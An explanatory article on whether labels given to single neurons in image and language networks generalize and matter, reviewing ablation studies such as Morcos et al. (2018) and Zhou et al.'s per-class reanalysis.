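# Single-neuron interpretations that failed to generalize or matter

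## What does it mean to interpret a single neuron, and why did it look promising?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or a next word, through a very large number of small calculations. Training, rather than programmers, determines those calculations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, so the people who train a network end up with a working system but no explanation of how it works. The field of interpretability tries to find that explanation. One of its oldest approaches is to find out what makes each neuron respond and label it accordingly, such as "cat neuron", "lamp detector" or, in a language model that OpenAI researchers studied in 2017, "sentiment neuron".

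Two experiments made such labels doubtful. In 2018, a team at DeepMind found that the neurons in image networks that responded most selectively to one class of image were no more important to performance than neurons nobody could interpret. In 2021, a team at Google found neurons in the language model BERT that seemed to represent different concepts in different collections of sentences. Both results were surprising because labelling neurons had a respectable history in brain science and some striking successes in computing.

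### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron, or unit, computes one number as a network turns its input into an output. In the textbook case, it multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. If the three neurons below it output 2, 0 and 1, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5, and the neuron outputs 1.5. If they output 0, 2 and 1, the sum is −1.5, and the neuron outputs 0. A neuron's output on a particular input to the network is called its activation, and people say that the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

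Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images in the 2010s, apply the same set of weights at many positions in an image. Each position yields a number, and together these numbers form a grid called a feature map. Researchers usually count the whole map as one unit because every entry measures the same pattern in a different place.

Transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and later language models, keep a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each word or word fragment, and each layer updates it. Each entry in the list is a hidden-state coordinate, and the base version of BERT has 768 of them at every layer. A coordinate is not quite a neuron in the textbook sense, because no single weighted sum with a cut-off at zero produces it. But researchers use the word loosely. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts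 any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, and the Google team's BERT study also calls coordinates neurons.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and on some input their activations are 1.5, 0 and 2. If we multiply these by weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 and add the results, we get 0.9 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.5. The three weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and 2.5 is how far this input lies along it. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give 1.5, the first neuron's activation, so a single neuron is a direction with all the weight on one entry. There are infinitely many other directions, and the meaningful ones may not line up with the neurons.

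### How a neuron gets its label

The most common method is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look at those at the top of the list, called its top-activating examples. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) standardised this inspection in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. For each unit, they took the 60 images with the highest activation and located the region responsible in each by covering small patches (about 5,000 placements per image) and recording where the activation changed. They then showed the 60 cut-out regions to paid online workers, who described the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The share of images that fitted the theme was the unit's "precision". Around 60% of the units in each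 layer scored above 75%, and the team analysed the labels of only those units.

Researchers can also build an input that strongly activates a neuron, rather than search for one. A program starts from an image, calculates how small changes to each pixel would alter the activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is called activation maximisation, because the program looks for the input x that maximises f(x), the neuron's activation. The size of x is usually limited so that the program can't raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The method is awkward for text because a word can't change by a small amount. For images, the raw result is often noise, so later versions search only among pictures that a second, image-generating network can produce. These pictures look more natural, but they also reflect the second network's biases. *Are there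 any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether volunteers could recognise objects in panels of such images. For units in two hidden layers, fewer than 5% of panels led at least 80% of viewers to see a common object. The figure was 59% for output units, which training ties to named categories.

Both of these methods depend on a person's judgment. The alternative is to start from data in which people have already marked where each concept occurs, such as which pixels show a lamp or which words are verbs. A program uses a threshold to turn the neuron's activations into a yes-or-no map, then measures the map's overlap with each concept, normally as the area they share divided by the total area that either covers. If the neuron is "on" at 50 pixels, the lamp covers 50, and 25 coincide, the score is 25/75, or one third. The program labels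 the neuron with the highest-scoring concept. Network Dissection, the best-known version for images, accepts a label if its score is above 0.04. These methods can only assign concepts that somebody thought to annotate.

Labelling a neuron doesn't change the network, but ablating it does. The experimenter fixes the neuron's activity at a constant, usually zero, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A large drop means that the rest of the network depended on the neuron, but a small one can mean either that it didn't or that other neurons carry the same information.

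### From the frog's eye to the cat neuron

Neuroscientists used the method of top-activating examples before it was applied to artificial networks. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity in a fibre, and then for the aspect of the stimulus that kept the response steady while everything else about it varied. The second step is a stricter check than many later labels for artificial neurons received. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who had worked on the same cells, doubted much of this when he first heard of it. But in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), he explained that the cells were performing "feature extraction", which engineers were then coming to see as the first step in recognising complex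 patterns.

In 1972, Barlow turned this idea into a general theory in *Single Units and Sensation*, the paper that named the "neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology". He proposed five "dogmas", which he called speculative (they are reprinted on Information Philosopher's web page *Horace Barlow*). The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. The fifth is that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its feature is present. Labelling a neuron with a word based on its strongest responses relies on something close to these two assumptions. David Marr, a vision scientist, objected that describing what cells do doesn't explain what the computation is for.

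A joke did more than theory to spread the idea. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts how Jerome Lettvin, of the frog experiments, told an MIT class in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. The patient still understands the word "mother" but has lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moves on to "grandmother cells". That became the name for any hypothetical neuron that responds to one complex, specific thing. No one found direct evidence for such cells, and in Barwich's account neuroscientists mostly forgot the idea without disproving it. The surgeon's method of removing the cells and checking what the patient had lost was nonetheless a sound way to test what they encoded.

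*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) was explicitly motivated by the idea of grandmother neurons. The team, at Google and Stanford, trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. They trained it only to reconstruct its input from a sparse code. They then tested whether any neurons could distinguish faces, human bodies or cats from other pictures, and some could. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) told the public that a network "had never been told what a cat was" but contained a neuron that responded strongly to cats.

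The result was remarkable for 2012, but the accuracy was modest. The best cat neuron classified 74.8% of the test images correctly (one table in the paper has 74.6%). Since cats made up 10,000 of the 28,409 images, answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. The best face neuron did better, at 81.7%, and a control experiment supported it: when the team removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The images that activated the cat neuron most, and its synthesised optimal input, did look like cats, but Le and colleagues did not ablate the neuron. They did show that the trained network was a better starting point for recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but that result reflects all its neurons together.

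The object detectors of Zhou and colleagues made a stronger case. Their network learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without labels for the objects in them. Its last convolutional stage had 256 units, each a 6-by-6 map. The team labeled 15 units as building detectors, nine as people detectors and six as lamp detectors, each of the six responding most to a different kind of lamp, while 115 units detected no object. There was also a hint that the network used these detectors to classify scenes. Objects with more detectors tended to be more useful for telling scenes apart (a correlation of 0.84), and when the team stripped bedroom pictures down to the minimum that the network still classified correctly, the bed remained in 87% of cases. This shows that the network relied on beds, but not whether it relied on any particular bed unit,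 because the experiment removed parts of pictures and left the units alone.

### Two claims in one label

Calling a neuron a "cat neuron" makes two claims. The first is that the neuron responds to cats in general, including cats in pictures nobody has examined. The second is that the network uses the neuron for cats, so changing the neuron changes what the network does with them. The label generalizes if the first claim is true, and the neuron matters if the second is true.

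Whether a neuron's label generalizes and whether the neuron matters to the network are separate questions, as an invented example shows. A network that sorts photographs of pets gets 94% of cats right. Neuron A fires on practically every cat in every photograph anyone can find, and on nothing else, so the label "cat" generalizes. But setting A to zero leaves accuracy on cats at 94%, because the next layer gets the same information from a dozen other neurons, so A doesn't matter. Neuron B was also labeled "cat", based on photographs taken in living rooms. Setting B to zero lowers accuracy on those cats to 60%, so the network clearly depends on it there. In photographs from a farm, however, B doesn't fire on the cats in the barn but does fire on an old sofa in the yard. It had been responding to upholstery, which was a good sign of a cat only when the cats were indoors.

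Something like the first half of B's story happens in real networks. Gale and colleagues ran 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet pictures through AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, and found a unit for which 59 of the top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. By the 75% standard, it is a butterfly detector. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and another 72 Monarchs gave an activation of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also admits many other pictures. At the threshold that best balances missed Monarchs against wrongly admitted pictures, over 99% of the pictures admitted are not Monarchs. This is partly because fewer than two in every thousand pictures are Monarchs, so a threshold that wrongly admits only one in ten of the other pictures still admits about 72,000 of them. Even so, a top-60 list provides very little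 information about how the unit responds to the other 700,000 pictures. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines a test of each claim for language models. Its example is a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003". The first test is observational and checks whether the neuron fires on all the strings that fit the label, and only on those. Passing it shows at most that the network encodes the concept. In the second test, researchers intervene on the neuron to find out whether the network uses the concept. They record the neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the model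 stores the year in this neuron, its answer should switch to 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in any way that this task depends on. The neuron could still have an effect on some other task, though each further failure makes that less likely.

People hope to use labelled neurons for practical tasks. Sajjad and colleagues list controlling bias and shrinking models by removing the less useful neurons, and Huang and colleagues add safety assessment. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that screens loan applications uses the applicant's sex, and finds a neuron labelled "female applicant". If the label is accurate only on the applications used to find it, the auditor can't infer anything from the neuron being inactive on a new one. Even with a label that is accurate everywhere, the neuron's activity isn't evidence of discrimination if the model doesn't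 use the neuron. An engineer who tries to repair the model by setting the neuron to zero faces the same two problems. The edit may leave the decisions unchanged, or it may change decisions on applications where the neuron was responding to something else.

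## Does deleting a class-selective neuron hurt the network?

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind deleted neurons one at a time from three image classifiers and compared the damage with how strongly each neuron had favoured a single class. The strongly selective neurons were no more important than the others. In the rest of the paper, the team studied networks that memorise their training data, and the results gave them reason to suspect that selective neurons might even do harm.

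### Three networks and a way to delete units

The smallest network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The next was an 11-layer convolutional network with 64 to 512 feature maps per layer. It learned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. The largest was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers. It learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

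The team ablated units by setting their activations to zero, a whole feature map at a time in the convolutional networks, and left the weights unchanged. They then measured how much this increased the loss, the error score that training tries to lower, on test images. The loss rises when the network assigns less probability to the right class, so it can reveal damage too slight to change the network's top answer.

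Ablation stops a unit's activity from depending on the image by fixing it at a constant, which need not be zero. Any constant would do this, but one that the unit would almost never produce could disrupt the rest of the network for reasons unrelated to the lost information. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the unit's average activity by deleting more and more feature maps in CIFAR-10 networks. Fixing the maps at their averages did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, although the average might seem safer. One possible reason is that these units replace every negative sum with zero, so later layers have often received zeros from them but may rarely have received a constant average. The team used zero in all their other experiments. However, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in fully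 connected networks in which the average did slightly less damage.

### Measuring class selectivity

The team borrowed their measure of selectivity from neuroscience. For each unit, they computed the average activity on the test images of each class, after averaging over all positions in the case of a feature map. They called the highest of these class averages m_max and the average over all the other classes m_rest. The selectivity index is

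selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest).

It is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes on average, and 1 if the unit is active only for one class.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on each of the other nine. Its index is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Another unit averages 0.9 on five classes and 0.1 on the other five. Its m_max is also 0.9, but four of the remaining nine classes average 0.9, so m_rest is (4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 9, or about 0.46. Its index is about 0.44 / 1.36, or 0.33.

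By this measure the five-class unit is much less selective, but it carries information about more classes. If both units respond identically to every image within a class, seeing the five-class unit's activation halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. The cat unit's activation usually rules out only cats, so it provides about 0.47 bits on average. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their selectivity experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, whichever classes it separates.

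Another weakness of the index is that it compares only averages. A unit that outputs 10 on 2% of cat pictures and 0.1% of all other pictures, and 0 on the rest, has averages of 0.2 and 0.01. Its index is 0.19 / 0.21, or about 0.9, although it misses 98% of cat pictures. Similar cases seem to be common in practice. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in one layer of AlexNet and found 1,487 with an index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 90% of their top 60 images came from one class. A high index therefore doesn't make a unit a reliable detector, and many of the "selective" units in such experiments may not deserve a class name.

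### Selectivity did not predict damage

The team used Spearman's correlation to compare the units' ranking by selectivity with their ranking by importance, meaning the damage their deletion causes. The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. In the MNIST network it was 0.095, so the selectivity ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the importance ranking. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when deleted.

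In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a feature map's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so more selective ones tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, deleting highly selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

The negative figure for CIFAR-10 should be read with care because it pools units from different layers. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity increases with depth and that deletions in early layers do more damage. These trends could produce a negative correlation even if selective units were more important within every layer, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. For example, a small network might have two early-layer units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them raises the loss by 0.05 and 0.06. Its two late-layer units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them raises the loss by 0.01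 and 0.02. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the rank correlation across all four units is −0.6.

Amjad and colleagues argued that this had happened. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks for each setting. They thought that deleting single units would reveal little, since large networks usually have spares, so they deleted units cumulatively, in order of either mutual information or their own selectivity measure. When they ranked all the units in a network together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, deleting the selective and informative units generally hurt more than deleting the others, provided that the networks used ReLU, the standard activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs.

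Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The two teams' networks differed in several ways that could account for the disagreement. One was convolutional and the other wasn't. Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks also used batch normalization, a training technique discussed below, and this technique made the relationship less clear in Amjad and colleagues' experiments too. The two studies agree that selectivity is a bad guide to importance when comparing units from different layers.

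A later test on ImageNet also found that depth matters. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten 50-layer ResNets and deleted feature maps cumulatively, either from most to least selective or in random order. Random deletion did more damage in the first three of the network's four main blocks, as the 2018 result would suggest, but deleting the most selective maps first did more damage in the last block. This makes sense because the network's final decision depends on class information from that block. Morcos co-wrote this study, which narrows his earlier conclusion.

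There are also exceptions outside image networks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 neurons in a general-purpose audio model that were specific to both classical music and jazz. Setting all 26 to zero affected genre classification more than zeroing random neurons did.

### Two further checks

Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information in place of the selectivity index. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of the damage from deleting a unit, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The main result is therefore less likely to be only an artifact of the index, which would have undervalued units like the five-class one above.

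The other check used the weights. Engineers who prune networks, shrinking them by removing feature maps, had found that they could use the L1 norm of a map's filter (the sum of the absolute values of its weights) to predict the effect of removing that map. The team reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with the L1 norm. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

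This argument is weaker than it looks, because two good predictors of the same thing don't have to correlate with each other. If selectivity and the L1 norm each correlate with importance at 0.6, they can still be uncorrelated, since each may capture a different part of what makes a unit important. But if each correlates with importance at 0.8, they must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more. So the check rules out selectivity as a strong predictor only if the L1 norm is a strong one, and the team relied on the pruning literature for evidence that it is.

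More recent evidence suggests that large weights are an imperfect sign of importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that removing the 10% of neurons with the highest weights caused a loss that retraining could not repair. But the top 0.1% accounted for most of this loss, and networks recovered fully when other high-weight groups were removed. The paper also found that removing a single parameter from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes it hard to rank parameters by importance. Morcos and colleagues removed whole feature maps and measured loss, so their signal should have been stronger. Still, the same problem may affect any ranking made by deleting parts of a large network one by one.

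### Networks that memorise are easier to break

The "generalization" in the paper's title is how well a network handles images it hasn't seen in training. Large networks can reach nearly perfect accuracy on their training images even when the labels are randomly shuffled, so that one frog is labelled "truck" and another "cat". No visual pattern can predict such labels, so the network has to memorise them image by image. The team trained networks on datasets with different fractions of shuffled labels, then tested how well each network performed after neurons were deleted.

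They used cumulative ablation. They deleted a few randomly chosen units, measured accuracy on the training images, and repeated this until none were left to delete and accuracy had fallen to chance. They did this with ten random orders. In the MNIST network they deleted units from every layer, and in the other two they deleted only feature maps from the last three layers. They had to use training accuracy because a network can't do better than chance on new images whose labels are random.

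As neurons were deleted at random, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true ones, although the loss didn't always track the fraction of shuffled labels exactly. Morcos and colleagues had expected the earlier loss. A network that has to store thousands of unrelated facts needs more of its capacity than one that has found the real pattern, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something it needs.

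Deleting units only tests the directions that line up with single neurons. To test arbitrary directions, the team also added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation. The memorising networks were again more fragile. The paper's claim about "single directions" needed this second test because the deletion result might have applied only to the neuron axes.

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the team also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that generalized best withstood deletions better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, the relationship looked more like a jump between two groups than a smooth trend, though some of the trend also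 appeared within groups. The team thought the jump might be an artefact of the kinds of solution training tends to find. The team varied the learning rate deliberately to get networks of different quality, so the learning rate may have affected both generalization and robustness without either causing the other.

If robust networks generalize better, one could estimate how well a network generalizes without setting aside test data. Morcos and colleagues tried this by training 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. They measured each network's robustness as the area under its ablation curve, which is larger the longer accuracy holds up. Robustness had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and chose the most robust, they picked the best setting only 13% of the time, but one of the best five 83%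 of the time. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best. In an MNIST network, robustness also began to fall when the network started to overfit, meaning that it kept improving on the training data while getting worse on new data.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, later found a similar contrast inside a single network. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled training images, they searched for the most important units and zeroed them one at a time until the network's answer changed. This took 15.7 units on average for a correctly labelled image and 5.1 for a mislabelled one. Removing the units behind a mislabelled image also did less harm to the rest of the training set. Each memorised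 example therefore seems to depend on a few units spread over several layers, while ordinary examples depend on more units. A unit's importance for a particular image gives us no reason to expect it to be selective for a class.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout, a common training method meant to discourage reliance on single units, sets a random fraction of units to zero at each training step, so the network has to learn to do without them. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a memorising network with enough capacity could get around this by making only as many copies of its information across units as the dropout fraction requires. They trained MNIST networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the results fitted this explanation. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout fraction, but beyond it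 they were far more fragile than networks trained on true labels, which were about equally robust at all three fractions.

Engineers use batch normalization to make training faster and more stable. It rescales each unit's activity during training, using the mean and spread over the current batch of examples. Deleting feature maps did consistently and substantially less damage to CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalization than to those trained without it. In the networks without it, a large fraction of feature maps were highly selective for one class. Batch normalization made feature maps much less selective but increased the mutual information between them and the classes. It seems to favour units like the earlier example that responds to five classes over ones like the unit that responds only to cats.

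This result led the team to suggest that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful*" to a network. They reasoned that batch normalization improves networks and also makes their units less selective. But batch normalization changes many other things about training, so the improvement might have nothing to do with selectivity. The cumulative ablations don't settle the question either, because the team deleted units in random order, which doesn't show what the selective ones contribute. Morcos and colleagues themselves wrote that further work would have to determine whether selectivity helps or hurts. One way is to train networks to be more or less selective and compare them, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) did.

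### What the paper claimed, and the "cat neurons"

Morcos and colleagues showed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much deleting it hurts the network's overall performance. They did not show that every selective unit is useless, or that all units matter equally. In an appendix, they explained that some directions may well be more important than others, and that there may be ways to predict which, but that class selectivity isn't one. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review co-written by two members of the team, restated the finding, saying that the units critical to a network were just as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. The original experiments measured performance averaged over all classes, which can hide serious damage to a single class, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in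 CNNs via Ablation* (2018) soon pointed out.

The paper also warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on synthesising a unit's optimal input, "may be misleading". The deletion experiments support this warning insofar as they show that a clear picture of what excites a unit is not evidence that the network needs the unit. They did not test whether such pictures describe the unit accurately. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) illustrated that separate problem with another researcher's example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to random visual noise, like the static on an old television. A program that searches for the neuron's optimal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that normally activate the neuron.

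DeepMind publicized the results in a blog post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), which stated that "cat neurons" were "no more important than confusing neurons". This is a fair summary if a cat neuron is a unit with a high selectivity index, but the post went further and equated "selective" with "easily interpretable". It described interpretable neurons as active only for images of one category, and contrasted them with neurons that respond to seemingly random sets of pictures. But it left out the paper's suggestion that selective units might be harmful.

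The difference matters because a unit can be easy to interpret without being selective for a class. A unit that responds to wheels would be active for cars, trucks and buses. Its selectivity index would be fairly low, so the experiment would place it near the confusing neurons, even though it is easy to label. The paper stated that it had measured class selectivity, not feature selectivity, and that it was unclear whether the results would carry over to units that respond to features such as wheels or fur.

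In Gale and colleagues' experiment with volunteers, most viewers could recognise the synthesised images for only a few units in one convolutional layer of AlexNet. For those units, the object that people named never matched the class with the highest average activity. For example, viewers agreed that the images for one unit showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its class according to the selectivity index was "monitor".

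## Can a neuron be dispensable on average and still matter?

If a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene stopped recognising bedrooms altogether, its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. An experiment that averages the damage over all classes could easily miss this. Bolei Zhou, who led the 2014 study of object detectors, therefore measured the damage to each class separately when he repeated the DeepMind deletions with Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

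They trained both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and on Places, photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then deleted one unit at a time and measured the change in accuracy on pictures the networks had not seen in training, 200 per class for Places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

### The bed unit

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded most strongly to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

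These figures are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the average. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by about 0.04. An overall loss of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed over all 365 classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of that.

Other units showed the same pattern. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, deleting a unit that responded to wheels did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part of the object. Such a unit would score too low on DeepMind's selectivity index. A few classes improved slightly after each deletion, but they had no obvious connection to what the unit responded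 to.

For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points. Yet no single deletion in the three layers that the team plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The team also deleted units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose loss would most reduce accuracy on a particular class. Five deletions lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average and ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting the same number of random units made almost no difference.

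Zhou's team then examined which properties of a unit correlated with each kind of damage. Removing more selective units did less harm to overall accuracy, as in the DeepMind study, but more harm to the worst-hit class. Removing units with large weights did more harm to both. How well a unit matched a visual concept, such as "bed", also predicted the damage to the worst-hit class, but less strongly than class selectivity did. The team attributed this to concept-aligned units spreading their contribution over many classes. Their plots count a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so the correlations there have the opposite signs from those described here.

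### How much of the damage is chance?

The accuracy drop in the worst-hit of 365 classes may be partly due to chance. Any change to a network tips some borderline pictures from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes roughly cancel over the whole dataset, but in some classes the losses will outnumber the gains by chance, and the worst-hit class will tend to be one of them.

Suppose deleting a unit has no true effect on accuracy in any class, but in each class of 200 pictures it changes an average of eight from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The net change in a class would have a standard deviation of about four pictures, or two percentage points. Among 365 classes, the largest drop would be about 12 pictures, or six points, by chance alone. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes of 50 pictures, the same rate of changes would produce a largest drop of about 13 points.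 The team's figure for drops above 10 points comes from Places, where chance inflates the largest drops less, but some of those drops may still be due in large part to chance.

The team partly controlled for this by comparing the effects of deleting units and deleting random directions in the same layer. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and a direction has weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The activations' component along that direction is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Removing it changes the activations to 1.56 and 2.08, which alters both units without silencing either. The team built a full set of such directions by applying a random rotation to the layer, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and again recorded the worst-hit class. Picking the largest of many drops inflates the result for random directions too, but the worst drops were larger for units, so chance selection alone doesn't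 explain the result.

However, the control doesn't show how much of a particular drop is real. The team published the comparison as curves, without a corrected estimate for each unit. Random directions also blend all the units in a layer, so they tend to be about equally active, while real units range from very active to nearly silent. Deleting an unusually active unit may disturb the network more than deleting a random direction, whatever the unit represents, which could raise the top of the units' curve.

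The identity of the worst-hit classes is better evidence. Noise would not explain why deleting a unit that responds to beds hurts youth hostels and bedrooms most. A loss of 23 points is also 46 pictures out of 200, far more than in the invented example. To test whether the match holds more generally, Zhou's team trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They used the units of three copies to train a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which class its deletion would hurt most. On the other two copies, the classifier was right for 38.7% of units when it used their match to visual concepts, and for 38.1% when it used class selectivity. A random guess among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. The two copies had 512 units between them in that layer, so the two results differ by only three units, too few to show that concepts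 are the better guide. But either result would be very unlikely if the worst-hit classes were mostly due to chance.

### Neurons with substitutes

Chance makes some units look more important than they are. Redundancy has the opposite effect, and measuring each class separately doesn't remove it.

Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 for every cat and 0 for everything else. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs, subtracts 0.5, and signals "cat" if the result is above zero. For a cat, the result is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If we delete either A or B, the result is 0.5, and the network still recognises the cat. If we delete both, the result is −0.5 for every picture, and the network recognises no cats. Testing the neurons one at a time therefore makes each appear to contribute nothing, although the network needs at least one of them to recognise cats.

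Meyes and colleagues found that deleting two neurons together from a small digit-reading network often did more damage than the two separate deletions added together. Amjad and colleagues cite this result as their reason for deleting neurons cumulatively. In their own CIFAR-10 networks, the fourth hidden layer was highly redundant. They had to delete about 250 of its 500 neurons, starting with the most informative, before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Deleting those 70 disabled the network, while deleting all the others had almost no effect, so most neurons in that layer were dispensable because they were inactive rather than because other neurons could replace them.

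A neuron can also matter without carrying any information about the class by itself. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off neurons whose combination determines the class. Suppose a picture shows a cat whenever exactly one of the two is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Knowing the state of one neuron leaves the chance of a cat at 50%, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero. A search for selective neurons would therefore miss it, even though deleting it by fixing it at zero would reduce the network from perfect accuracy to guessing.

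How much a network depends on a single "bed unit" is partly a result of how it was trained, even between networks that recognise beds equally well. Zhou's team trained another AlexNet with 50% dropout in its last convolutional layer. Deleting a single unit in that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and far fewer units matched a visual concept. Single deletions in the layer below did more damage than they had without dropout, so the specialisation may have moved there. Batch normalization also made single deletions less damaging to particular classes, across all the convolutional layers.

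### Small groups of units

If several units help the network recognize the same class, we can delete them together. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* with VGG-16, another convolutional network, trained on Places. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced accuracy on a given class. They ranked the units on training pictures, then deleted the top ones and measured accuracy on separate pictures. Deleting a unit that ranked high only by luck shouldn't reduce accuracy on the separate pictures, so this design largely removes the bias from selecting the units whose deletion did the most damage.

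Their main example was ski resorts. The test mixed equal numbers of ski resorts and other scenes, so guessing would score 50%. The intact network scored 81.4%. Deleting the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0%. Deleting the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team instead deleted the other 492 units, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, but its accuracy over all 365 kinds fell to 2.1%.

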